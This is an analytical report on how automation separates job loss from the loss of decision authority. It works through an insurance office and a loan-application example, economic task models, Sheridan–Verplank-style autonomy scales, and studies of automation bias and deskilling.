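# Labor displacement and loss of decision authority in heavily automated sectors

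## What is the difference between losing a job to a machine and losing a decision to it?

Automation can take away people's jobs, and it can take away their say over what their workplace does. Either loss can occur without the other, though public debate often treats them as one.

An insurance company with forty claims clerks could buy software that reads claim forms, looks up policies and drafts letters, and then dismiss twenty of the clerks. The remaining twenty would still write the rules on what counts as water damage, decide disputed claims, and change the software's result when they thought it wrong, so the office would lose half its jobs but almost none of its authority. If the company instead kept all forty at the same pay and installed a model that approves or refuses each claim, the clerks would send out the results and answer the telephone. They would keep their jobs but lose all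 authority over claims, because they could not alter a refusal and had no part in choosing the model's objective.

### Tasks, jobs and decisions

A task is a unit of work with an output, such as checking a date or drafting a letter. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Task substitution occurs when a machine does a task that a person used to do. Labor displacement occurs when an occupation employs fewer people, or employs them for fewer hours, because machines do its tasks.

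Substituting software for human work makes displacement possible but does not guarantee it. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) tested software on the steps of a governance review in a synthetic environment. It explains that if demand stays fixed and the software does accepted work at the same quality, the organization needs fewer human hours and can manage with fewer posts. Whether it cuts posts depends on redeployment and on what new work arises. The paper also points out that giving the remaining people the title of supervisor does not restore the hours that the software removed, which is easy to forget when a firm announces that its staff have moved into oversight.

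Task substitution and labor displacement can diverge across a whole economy mainly because of new work. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe automation as a shift of tasks from labor to capital, which always lowers labor's share of the value produced and may lower demand for labor even while productivity rises. New tasks at which people do better than machines have the opposite effect. (Their "displacement effect" is the takeover of tasks by machines, which this report calls task substitution, not labor displacement.) The balance varies from place to place. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) compares three studies of industrial robots. In the United States, employment and wages fell in exposed local labor markets. Germany lost manufacturing jobs, but total local employment showed no comparable fall because services grew and fewer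 young people entered the factories. In Japan, cheaper robots raised employment because firms expanded their output.

None of these studies measures who holds decision authority, the power to settle what is done. It consists of at least three powers that different people can hold. The first is goal setting, which means choosing what a system should achieve, including its limits and thresholds. The insurer might want the model to keep payouts low, or to refuse as few honest claims as possible. The second is deciding a single case, such as whether to pay or refuse a claim. The third is override, the power to change or stop a decision before or after it takes effect. These powers differ greatly in reach, since a manager who moves the threshold for suspicion changes thousands of outcomes in an afternoon, while a clerk who overrides a refusal helps one claimant.

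*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) supports this split. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it distinguishes the entity that sets goals from the system it deploys to reach them. On this view, an insurer can hand every decision to software and remain in control, as long as it can reset the goal and the results follow. The paper adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so the insurer's clerks may have lost control of claims that their managers now control more closely. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, because a system disrupts what they were doing.

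### Formal and real authority

After a system takes over decisions, the organization chart usually still names a person as the decision-maker. That person has formal authority, the recognized right to decide under the rules or the chart. Real authority is effective control over what is decided. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) developed a theory of how the two separate, long before anyone applied it to AI. In the paper's examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up. Similarly, a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

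Real authority can differ from formal authority because it depends on who is informed. In their model, a subordinate looks for a worthwhile project and proposes it to his superior, who may also investigate for herself and can always reverse him. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If she is not, she does best to approve his proposal, because an alternative chosen blindly could easily be worse. If she is informed with probability E and he with probability e, his proposal settles the matter with probability (1 − E) × e. The superior has formal authority over every matter, but with E at 0.1 and e at 0.9, numbers picked only for illustration, she really decides 10 percent of them and the subordinate 81 percent. In the remaining 9 percent, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

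Several ordinary conditions make a superior less likely to be informed about the projects she approves. If she oversees too many matters, she has little time to learn about each, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that she will endorse many projects that do not serve her best. Urgency has the same effect, as does a rule that several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene.

The part of the theory about motivation applies poorly to software, because a human subordinate searches harder when his proposals stand a chance, and a claims model has no such incentive. The part about information applies well, because a supervisor who sees a score, a recommendation and a long queue is in the position of the uninformed superior. Approving is often sensible for her, but in the theory this is only because her interests and the subordinate's overlap. For a machine, the counterpart of a subordinate's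 interests is the objective function, the quantity that engineers built it to maximize or minimize. Where that quantity departs from what the organization wants, the supervisor's approvals pass the error on. A person who has formal authority over automated decisions, but seldom could or would change a wrong one, is a nominal supervisor.

Writing on AI does not always use these terms in their original sense. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) associates a machine's superior information with formal authority and the worker's judgment of context with real authority, though it also cites an economic model of why a firm might withhold decisions from a better-performing AI. In Aghion and Tirole's scheme, superior information produces real authority. Their usage is more helpful for automated workplaces, where the person with formal authority often knows less about the case than the machine.

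A person can follow a machine's advice without losing authority to it. A clerk who has checked the model's record on roof damage and therefore accepts its estimates still makes the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, makes the same distinction for individuals. It examines whether deference leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not their own, rather than treating deference as harmful in itself.

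### The four combinations

People can keep or lose their jobs, and they can keep or lose authority, which makes four combinations. They may keep both, as when software takes over the arithmetic and the clerks spend the time on harder claims under rules they wrote. Some may lose their jobs while the remaining staff keep authority, as at the insurer that dismissed twenty clerks. Each remaining employee may then govern far more claims, so authority can become more concentrated even though people still hold it. People may keep their jobs but lose authority, as in the office where forty clerks pass on results they cannot change. Or they may lose both, as when the company closes the office and leaves the model to settle claims under a goal that nobody revisits.

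Most real workplaces fall between these extremes. A firm might cut a tenth of its staff and let the rest override the system but give them no say in its goal. The answer also depends on whose authority is at issue, since a clerk's loss may be a gain for the engineer who sets the threshold or the outside supplier who trained the model.

### How the three main sectors work

Algorithmic trading, content moderation and online advertising are useful places to look because software in all three already makes single decisions in enormous numbers.

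In algorithmic trading, an investment firm's program reads the prices on an exchange, uses rules or a statistical model to determine what to buy or sell, and sends the order without human approval. The exchange's computers match buy orders with sell orders, commonly by best price and then by time of arrival. Staff at the firm choose the strategy, set limits on how much the program may hold or lose, and can switch it off.

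A social media platform receives more posts than its staff could read, so software estimates how likely each post is to break the platform's rules. Depending on that estimate, the platform leaves the post up, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Employees write the rules and set the thresholds for each action, and users can often appeal.

When a person opens a web page or an app, the seller of an advertising slot runs an auction for it while the page loads. Programs bid for advertisers based on predictions of how likely the person is to click or buy, and the auction software picks a winner and calculates the price. Many advertisers now set only a goal and a budget and leave the bids to autobidding software.

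### Why losing jobs can mean losing influence

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that, on the scale of a society, losing jobs to machines contributes to losing authority to them. If so, the two are not separate problems, each with its own remedy. The paper uses "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden seizure of power by machines.

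Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence large institutions both through explicit means such as voting and because the institutions have needed human labor and thought to function. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep wage earners productive and reasonably content, and an employer who needs skilled staff has to offer terms they will accept. If AI becomes the cheaper or better alternative in most of these roles, institutions will need people less and have less reason to accommodate them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or any official deciding that citizens matter less. Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to measure the decline in human influence, but their argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not on findings about any present economy.

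The nearest thing to evidence is an analogy with states that live on natural resources. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future government that taxes AI capital with oil-funded governments such as those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the governments have spent a good part of their oil income on their citizens. The correction fits the argument about authority, because those citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway fits the analogy less well. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) describes it as a mineral-rich democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so its example is more reassuring for countries whose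 institutions are already strong than for others. The same paper estimates that in twelve industrialized economies a lower labor share would have gone with higher wages. If that is right, pay could rise while the economy came to depend less on labor, and workers' loss of bargaining power would not show up in wage data.

Automation can reduce people's influence by weakening their bargaining power. It can also do so through direct delegation, even if nobody loses a job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people and institutions handing consequential decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. If no realistic way back remains, people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Competition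 may push this process along. *Who's in Charge?* considers teams of people and AI that outcompete purely human teams while the values in their output drift away from what people alone would have produced, even though the people in these teams still have jobs.

Losing a job to a machine and losing a decision to it call for different remedies. Giving the insurer's clerks more time and better information would restore some of their authority over claims, but it would not help citizens whose government no longer depends on their work. Paying dismissed clerks a generous income would not change the model's role in deciding claims.

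One could reply to Kulveit and colleagues that other institutions will make up for the loss. For example, the state can redistribute income, and democratic culture can hold the state to account. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this a shell game. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but it shifts the burden to an institution that may itself come to depend less on people. The post is right that the answers cannot all depend on one another, but the institutions might not all weaken at the same time or at the same speed.

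Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that would slow it. They show a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who struck for limits on AI in 2023. He expects more resistance because the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals who may be better placed to organize. He also disputes the assumption of a fairly uniform rollout, because the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI so differently.

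These objections weaken the forecast of a smooth, global decline more than they weaken its premise, that institutions respond to people partly because they need them. Jedlička does not directly contest that premise. He allows that some paths may end in the kind of disempowerment the scenarios describe, and that events could follow them for a long time before unrest broke out. He also concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. His examples of resistance are not all equally durable, either. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and the writers had leverage in 2023 because the studios needed scripts. If AI could supply the scripts, striking would lose much of its force, and opponents would have to rely on votes, law or disruption. How soon resistance forms therefore matters a great deal, because workers who organize while employers still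 need them can bargain for rules that stay in force after employers stop needing them.

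## How do classifications of automation treat tasks and decisions?

Labor economists classify the tasks that make up jobs to explain who gains or loses work and pay when machines take over some of those tasks. Engineers classify how a person and a machine can share control of an operation, in order to design systems that people can run safely. Neither group set out to record who holds decision authority. This section applies the main schemes to a single loan application to show how much they still reveal about who holds that authority.

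### One loan application

Suppose a lender collects an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and a model uses these to estimate a 7 percent probability of default. The lender's software marks any application above 6 percent for refusal. A clerk opens the file, sees the mark and clicks to confirm it, and the software sends the applicant a refusal letter.

The 6 percent cut-off is itself a decision. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $600 and a default costs it $9,400. If the probability of default is p, the lender expects to make (1 − p) × 600 − p × 9,400, which is positive only when p is below 600 / (600 + 9,400), or 6 percent. Somebody chose to count only those two amounts. If the lender's directors also counted $200 in future business from each customer who repays, the cut-off would rise to about 7.8 percent, and the same applicant with the same estimate would get the loan.

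### How economists classify tasks

Most economists start from the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks that Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) drew in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if people do it without being able to write the rules down, as when a lawyer drafts an argument. They also separated manual from cognitive tasks, and argued that computers replace people in routine tasks but make them more productive in non-routine problem solving and communication.

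To measure this, they used ratings of occupations from a United States government dictionary of jobs, two of which come close to measuring decision authority. They measured routine cognitive work by how far a job requires people to keep to set limits, tolerances or standards. This rating covers workers who apply a limit but doesn't record who set it. They measured non-routine interactive work by responsibility for directing, controlling and planning activities. That is a kind of authority, but the rating applies to the whole occupation, so a manager who lost the responsibility to software but kept the job title would have the same score until somebody rated the occupation again. Exposure indices, which score occupations by how much of their work AI could perform or speed up, are built on similar task descriptions.

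Under this scheme, comparing an applicant's figures with a lending rule is routine cognitive work, which the lender's computer now does. Judging a borrower whose papers do not fit the rule used to count as non-routine. A model trained on past loans makes the boundary less clear, because nobody has to write down the rules it applies.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's formal model of automation and new tasks places tasks along a line from N − 1 to N, in order of how well people do them compared with machines. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, labor's share of income equals N − I. Automation raises I, which is the displacement effect, while new tasks for people raise N. If N is 1 and I rises from 0.4 to 0.5, labor's share falls from 60 to 50 percent. The average wage then rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20 percent.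 If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, labor's share returns to 60 percent.

In the lender's case, scoring has moved to the machines' part of the line. If the lender then hires people to check the scoring model for unfair patterns, it has created a new task. Setting the cut-off would be another point on the line, treated the same as typing the letter, because the task model doesn't account for how much one task affects others.

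Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), look at which tasks a machine removes from an occupation. If it removes the easier tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise. Fewer people qualify, so wages rise and employment falls. Removing the expert tasks has the opposite effect, because more people can do the remaining work. They found this pattern in four decades of data on American occupations. Accounting clerks, for example, became fewer but better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid.

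If judging borrowers was the hardest part of the loan clerk's job, the framework predicts lower pay for the clerks who now confirm results, and perhaps more of them. The framework is closer to describing authority than the other economic schemes are, since employers often give people discretion because of what they know. But people can have expertise without authority, or authority without expertise. A clerk with twenty years' experience of borrowers may not be allowed to reverse the software's decisions, and a director who knows little about credit may set the cut-off.

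The Pissarides Review, a British research program on work and wellbeing led by the economist Christopher Pissarides, uses a longer list of archetypes. Technology can displace workers from tasks, create new work, augment what workers can do, intensify work by making it faster or denser, let people act at a distance (telepresence), or match people with jobs and assignments. The loan clerk's case involves displacement, and probably intensification too if the lender now expects her to confirm 200 files a day where she once judged 20. Intensification affects authority because a clerk with two minutes for each file can hardly check it, but the archetype describes her workload, not her powers. Matching software does decide matters such as who gets which shift, but the label does not identify who wrote the allocation rule.

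All four economic schemes would class the loan application as partial task substitution, because the software scores it and the clerk still handles the file. The classification would be the same whether or not the clerk could reverse the software's refusals. That may be a reasonable simplification for explaining wages and employment, but it means the schemes cannot distinguish a clerk who decides from one who passes results on.

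### How engineers classify control

The best-known engineering scale began underwater. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people on the surface could operate submerged vehicles and mechanical arms with the help of a computer. Their scale has ten levels, which most people now know in the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave it in 2000:

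| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
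| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The loan application belongs at level 5 of the scale because the software chooses a single answer and the clerk approves its release with a click. This classification is more informative than "partial task substitution" because it at least separates choosing from approving.

The scale does not measure how a change affects applicants, as two changes to the example show. If the lender removed the click and gave clerks an hour to stop a letter, the system would move to level 6, even though perhaps no applicant would get a different answer. If the lender instead raised the cut-off from 6 to 7.8 percent, everyone with an estimate between those figures would get a loan, but the system would stay at level 5.

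The scale probably doesn't record who sets the goal because, in the work it was first used to describe, one person filled every role. An operator on the surface who wanted a nut taken off a bolt chose that goal, programmed the arm, watched it work and took over if it slipped. In lending, by contrast, these roles are divided among people who may never meet.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also replaced the single scale with four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The lender has automated the first two almost completely. Its system also chooses the action, which is carried out when the clerk clicks to approve it. The scheme can distinguish this lender from a competitor whose model produces the same estimate but whose clerks choose what to do about it. The economic schemes would struggle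 to make that distinction. However, the cut-off that turns an estimate into a refusal falls between analysis and choice, and a person set it months before this applicant applied. The scheme therefore counts this step as automated even though it contains an earlier human decision.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to another feature of the ten levels. They run along a single line from human control to computer control, which implies that people must give up one to get more of the other. He proposes two separate axes, so that a system can be high in both automation and human control. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal but lets the surgeon cut more precisely. In some cases he wants only one to be high, since an airbag has to act before anyone could intervene and a pianist wants to do the playing. He also quotes Sheridan's own remark,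 from 2000, that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

Shneiderman argues from examples and design principles rather than measurements, but the examples are enough to show that more automation does not have to mean less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still uses his two axes to separate failures of over-automation from failures of over-control. The lender is hard to place on this chart. Its automation is high, but control is relative to who holds it, as Chin and colleagues point out. A single axis for "human control" cannot separate the clerk, who has little, from the head of credit risk, who can move the cut-off.

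*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies AI agents by the role left to the user. AI agents are systems that carry out several steps and use tools with little or no instruction between steps. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, so a very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user at every step.

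One classification of AI agents defines five levels by the user's role and illustrates them with the same agent and the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI. An operator plans the work, and the agent helps on demand, for instance by suggesting search terms. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback but may have no means of taking over directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

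The loan clerk is an approver, and Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at that level. She has less power than the approver in their example, who specifies in advance which actions need approval, because a manager at the lender made that choice for her. They define the user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services, which could be the applicant who fills in the form, the clerk who opens the file or the department that set the system running. The applicant lacks even the off-switch that an observer has, so the level depends on whose position one takes.

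The same role name can also mean different things in different schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's user roles with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues that names the role of the AI. In the earlier scheme, a "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, so the system is under close direction. In Feng's, the consultant is a person whom the agent consults, and the system is largely self-directed.

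These details matter because organizations have begun to manage risk by autonomy level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to describe the autonomy of a company's agents, and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. The lender could satisfy a stricter rule by adding a second click, and its autonomy level would stay the same if somebody moved the cut-off.

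### Separating authority from autonomy

Several works from 2026 separate properties that the older scales combine. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it has permission to make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them. For example, a lender could give software narrow authority but high autonomy by letting it decide only loans below $1,000, without a clerk's confirmation. If the software could instead propose an answer on every loan, including mortgages, but needed a signature each time, it would have broad authority but low autonomy.

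Some classifications do not separate tasks from decisions. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its five autonomy levels by four dimensions of authority and then aligns them with Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This is convenient for a designer who wants one number, but the lender with the small unsupervised loans and the lender with the countersigned mortgages would get the same number if their differences cancel out.

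Trumpler and colleagues measure an agent's autonomy from records of single tasks, which show whether somebody delegated the task to the agent, whether the agent consulted anyone, and whether others worked on it jointly. They tried the measure in a simulated beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which the companies in a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. Companies further up the chain did better with more autonomy, while those nearer the customer did worse. The result comes from one game, but it supports their view, shared with Feng and colleagues, that autonomy is separate from capability.

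One weakness of such records is that they count consultation as evidence of outside control, so the clerk's click would count whether or not she had studied the file. The framework also assumes that "the human" owns the goal at every level, even as the agent takes over executing tasks, then forming them, then breaking down goals, and finally interpreting them. For the lender, the last step could be decisive. If the directors tell an agent to "keep losses reasonable" and the agent interprets this as a cut-off of 6 percent, the directors still formally own the goal, but the agent has chosen the cut-off that determines who gets a loan.

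*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, likewise treats delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. It lists autonomy separately from other characteristics, such as how closely someone monitors the task and whether anyone can undo the result. It also covers delegation from AI to people, as in ride-hailing and logistics, where software allocates tasks to workers and sets their performance measures. The loan clerk fits this description too, because software gives her a file, prompts her for one action and moves on to the next. The engineering scales classify her as the person who approves the machine's work, but one could as easily describe her as a worker to whom the machine has delegated that one action.

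*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) draws a further distinction, between doing the work and directing it, from a survey of what people want from AI agents. The survey asked 289 adults in the United States about 45 hypothetical uses, from booking travel to managing money, with each person judging nine. People who wanted the AI to take more of a lead also wanted it to do more of the task. But how much collaboration they thought a task needed was not independently linked to how much of it they wanted to automate. This suggests that human involvement is not simply the opposite of automation, since people would then have wanted less automation where they saw more need for collaboration.

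Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation has at least four parts: execution (how much of the task the AI performs), collaboration (how far the person stays involved), leadership (how much the AI directs the activity) and authority (whether consequential actions remain subject to human approval, review or override). There is less evidence for authority than for the other parts, because the questionnaire had no scale for it and only 8.8 percent of the usable written answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person. People may have taken this authority for granted, since they were asked how they would like the AI to do the task. The survey also concerned people's own affairs, in which they choose the goal themselves, whereas an employee may work toward a goal that her employer chose. Defining authority as approval, review or override leaves out who sets the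 goal.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, offer the scheme that could record the cut-off. They designed it for research done jointly by people and AI, and they have not tested it in practice. For every activity, it lists who performs the work and, separately, who may make the consequential decisions about it. Authority attaches to particular actions, such as proposing, approving, redirecting or stopping, so an AI agent in the role of critic may be able to point out an error but have no power to halt the work. Changing a rule counts as another action that somebody needs authority to take. For the lender, the list might look like this:

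| Activity | Who performs it | Who has authority over it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the applicant's risk | Model | Engineers who can retrain or replace it |
| Setting the cut-off | Head of credit risk | Directors, who can tell her to change it |
| Marking the application for refusal | Software | Clerk, if the lender lets her reverse it |
| Choosing which files need a clerk | Operations manager | Head of credit risk |
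| Confirming the refusal | Clerk | Her supervisor |

The table separates people whom the other schemes merge into one "human" or "user", and it has a row for the cut-off. It also shows where authority could move without changing who does the work. If the lender bought a complete system from a supplier that set the cut-off, the clerk's row would stay the same, but the authority in the second row would pass from the lender to the supplier.

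The last column of such a table can mislead if it is filled in from an organization chart, which tends to show formal authority. Zheng and colleagues warn that whoever selects the evidence and the alternatives can shape a decision without having any right to approve it. They regard human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks and override the recommendation in practice. By that standard, the clerk's authority over the refusal depends on what else is on her screen, how long she has to look at it and what happens to her when she disagrees.

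## Do people left in charge of automated decisions still decide?

A clerk with the authority to reverse an automated refusal can use it well only if she knows something about the applicant that the software missed. She usually has to read the file to find out, and the more accurate the software is, the less often that effort changes the decision. Her control over decisions can therefore weaken even if the rules and her job title stay the same.

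### When would an employer give an AI the final say?

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's theory to an employer with both a worker and an AI system. The AI takes over the superior's share of the investigating at no extra cost, and the employer decides in advance whether the worker or the AI has the final say.

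The employer faces several options and does not know what each is worth. The employer and the worker each value their own favorite option at 1. The worker's favorite is worth α to the employer, and the employer's favorite is worth β to the worker. The AI finds the employer's best option with probability E and otherwise returns nothing. The worker learns what the options are worth with probability e, which he can raise by working harder.

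If the worker has the final say, he picks his favorite option when he is informed and otherwise accepts the AI's proposal. If the AI has the final say, its choice stands when it is informed, and the worker's proposal counts only when the AI is uninformed. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. The employer's expected payoff is therefore eα + (1 − e)E if the worker has the final say, and E + (1 − E)eα if the AI has it.

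Suppose the worker chooses his effort e by weighing his expected gain from a discovery against the burden of the effort, e²/2. If he has the final say, a discovery gives him 1 instead of the βE he could expect by leaving the decision to the AI, so his best effort is e = 1 − βE. If he doesn't have the final say, a discovery helps him only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E, so his best effort drops to 1 − E. In both cases he works less as the AI improves.

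The table gives the results for α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, which means the employer likes the worker's choices fairly well, and the worker likes the employer's choices only half as much as his own.

| AI's success rate (E) | Who has the final say | Worker's effort (e) | Settled by the worker's knowledge | Settled by the AI | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Worker | 0.8 | 80% | 8% | 0.72 |
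| 0.4 | AI | 0.6 | 36% | 40% | 0.688 |
| 0.7 | Worker | 0.65 | 65% | 24.5% | 0.765 |
| 0.7 | AI | 0.3 | 9% | 70% | 0.772 |

The employer does better to leave the final say with the worker when using the weaker AI, but slightly better to give it to the AI when using the stronger one. The switch comes at E = 2/3. Nobody loses a job as a result, but at E = 0.7, giving the AI the final say reduces the share of matters settled by the worker's own knowledge from 65 to 9 percent, while the employer gains less than 1 percent.

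(The paper also prints a shortcut for this effort cost, under which the AI should have the final say whenever αβ is at most 1. Since neither α nor β can exceed 1, that would favor the AI every time. The shortcut comes from an inverted ratio of the two efforts and does not follow from the payoff equations, which produce the figures in the table.)

An employer with no AI would get 0.8 in this example, more than in any row of the table, because a worker with nothing to fall back on investigates everything. An AI improves on that only once E passes 0.75. Athey and colleagues therefore conclude that a firm may prefer a less reliable system than it could build. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the worker dislikes so much that he makes sure to find his own answer. The result depends heavily on how burdensome the worker finds the effort. A clerk with 200 files to confirm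 each day would not investigate all of them if the lender removed the software.

The model also assumes an employer who knows how good the AI is and deliberately assigns the final say. In practice, much of the shift in authority can happen without a deliberate decision. In the two rows where the worker keeps the final say, his effort still falls from 0.8 to 0.65 as the AI improves, so he loses some real authority while his formal authority stays the same. The AI in the basic version of the model never gives a wrong answer, whereas an office supervisor has to deal with confident mistakes.

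### Attention and skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the difficulty of supervising automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to human operators, including emergencies. Operators must watch for rare faults, although people find it hard to keep their attention on a display where little happens. When a fault occurs, they must take over by hand, with skills that have faded because the computer normally does the work. If the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, they also have no obvious standard by which to judge those decisions.

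Bainbridge based her argument on earlier research and industrial experience, and did not run an experiment of her own. Her "irony" has since become a general term. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines it as a solution that makes a problem larger, and extends the idea to the usual remedies for human error, such as training and procedures. This matters for oversight because organizations often respond to inattentive supervisors by adding more training and procedures.

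Doctors provide some direct evidence on loss of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centers in Poland that had introduced software to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before its introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. Still, Bainbridge would have expected this pattern, and it matters for override because a doctor who sees less on her own is less able to notice what the software misses.

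Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available information shows it to be wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two forms. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission when they act on a faulty recommendation. Earlier studies they review linked the bias to complex tasks and time pressure, and found less of it when people expected to be held accountable for their decisions. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore useful recommendations, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

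Automation bias also occurs with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Half the doctors received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The doctors with unaltered advice scored about 85 percent and those with the planted errors about 73 percent, although all had taken 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

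The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it could not test whether the doctors would have done better alone. It does show that trained professionals who were free to reject the AI's advice still accepted many of its errors. A newer model would presumably make fewer errors, but by Athey and colleagues' reasoning, doctors would then have less reason to look for them.

### Do better systems make worse supervisors?

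Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested that logic on professional recruiters. In his version of the theory, checking a candidate takes effort but always reveals the right answer. Suppose that effort is equivalent to a fifth of the value of a correct decision. The recruiter then checks only if the AI's signal leaves the chance of a good candidate between 20 and 80 percent. A more precise AI produces fewer doubtful signals, so the recruiter checks less often. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because he checks everyone, or with a perfect one, which he never needs to check. Errors occur in between, where the AI is good enough to trust but still sometimes wrong.

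For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, most of them in the United States, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job and had to pick the candidates whose mathematical ability passed a threshold. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the correct answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was almost perfect, about 85 percent accurate, or about 75 percent accurate. Recruiters with an AI were told how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice. The results below cover the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, and adjust for differences between the recruiters.

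| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score that includes confidence (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else, although they did not open noticeably more sections of it. They were also much more willing to go against the AI's recommendation.

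The evidence is weaker for the more famous claim that a worse AI led to better hiring decisions. The difference in correct decisions is only about one percentage point, and a gap that large would appear by chance around half the time if the two systems had the same effect. The difference is larger on the score that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision, but it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Any benefit from the weaker AI came mainly from recruiters with more hiring experience.

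Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers. The recruiters would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation from the better AI. Instead, they were right about 74 percent of the time. On his reading, they deferred to the AI too little, and a firm should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

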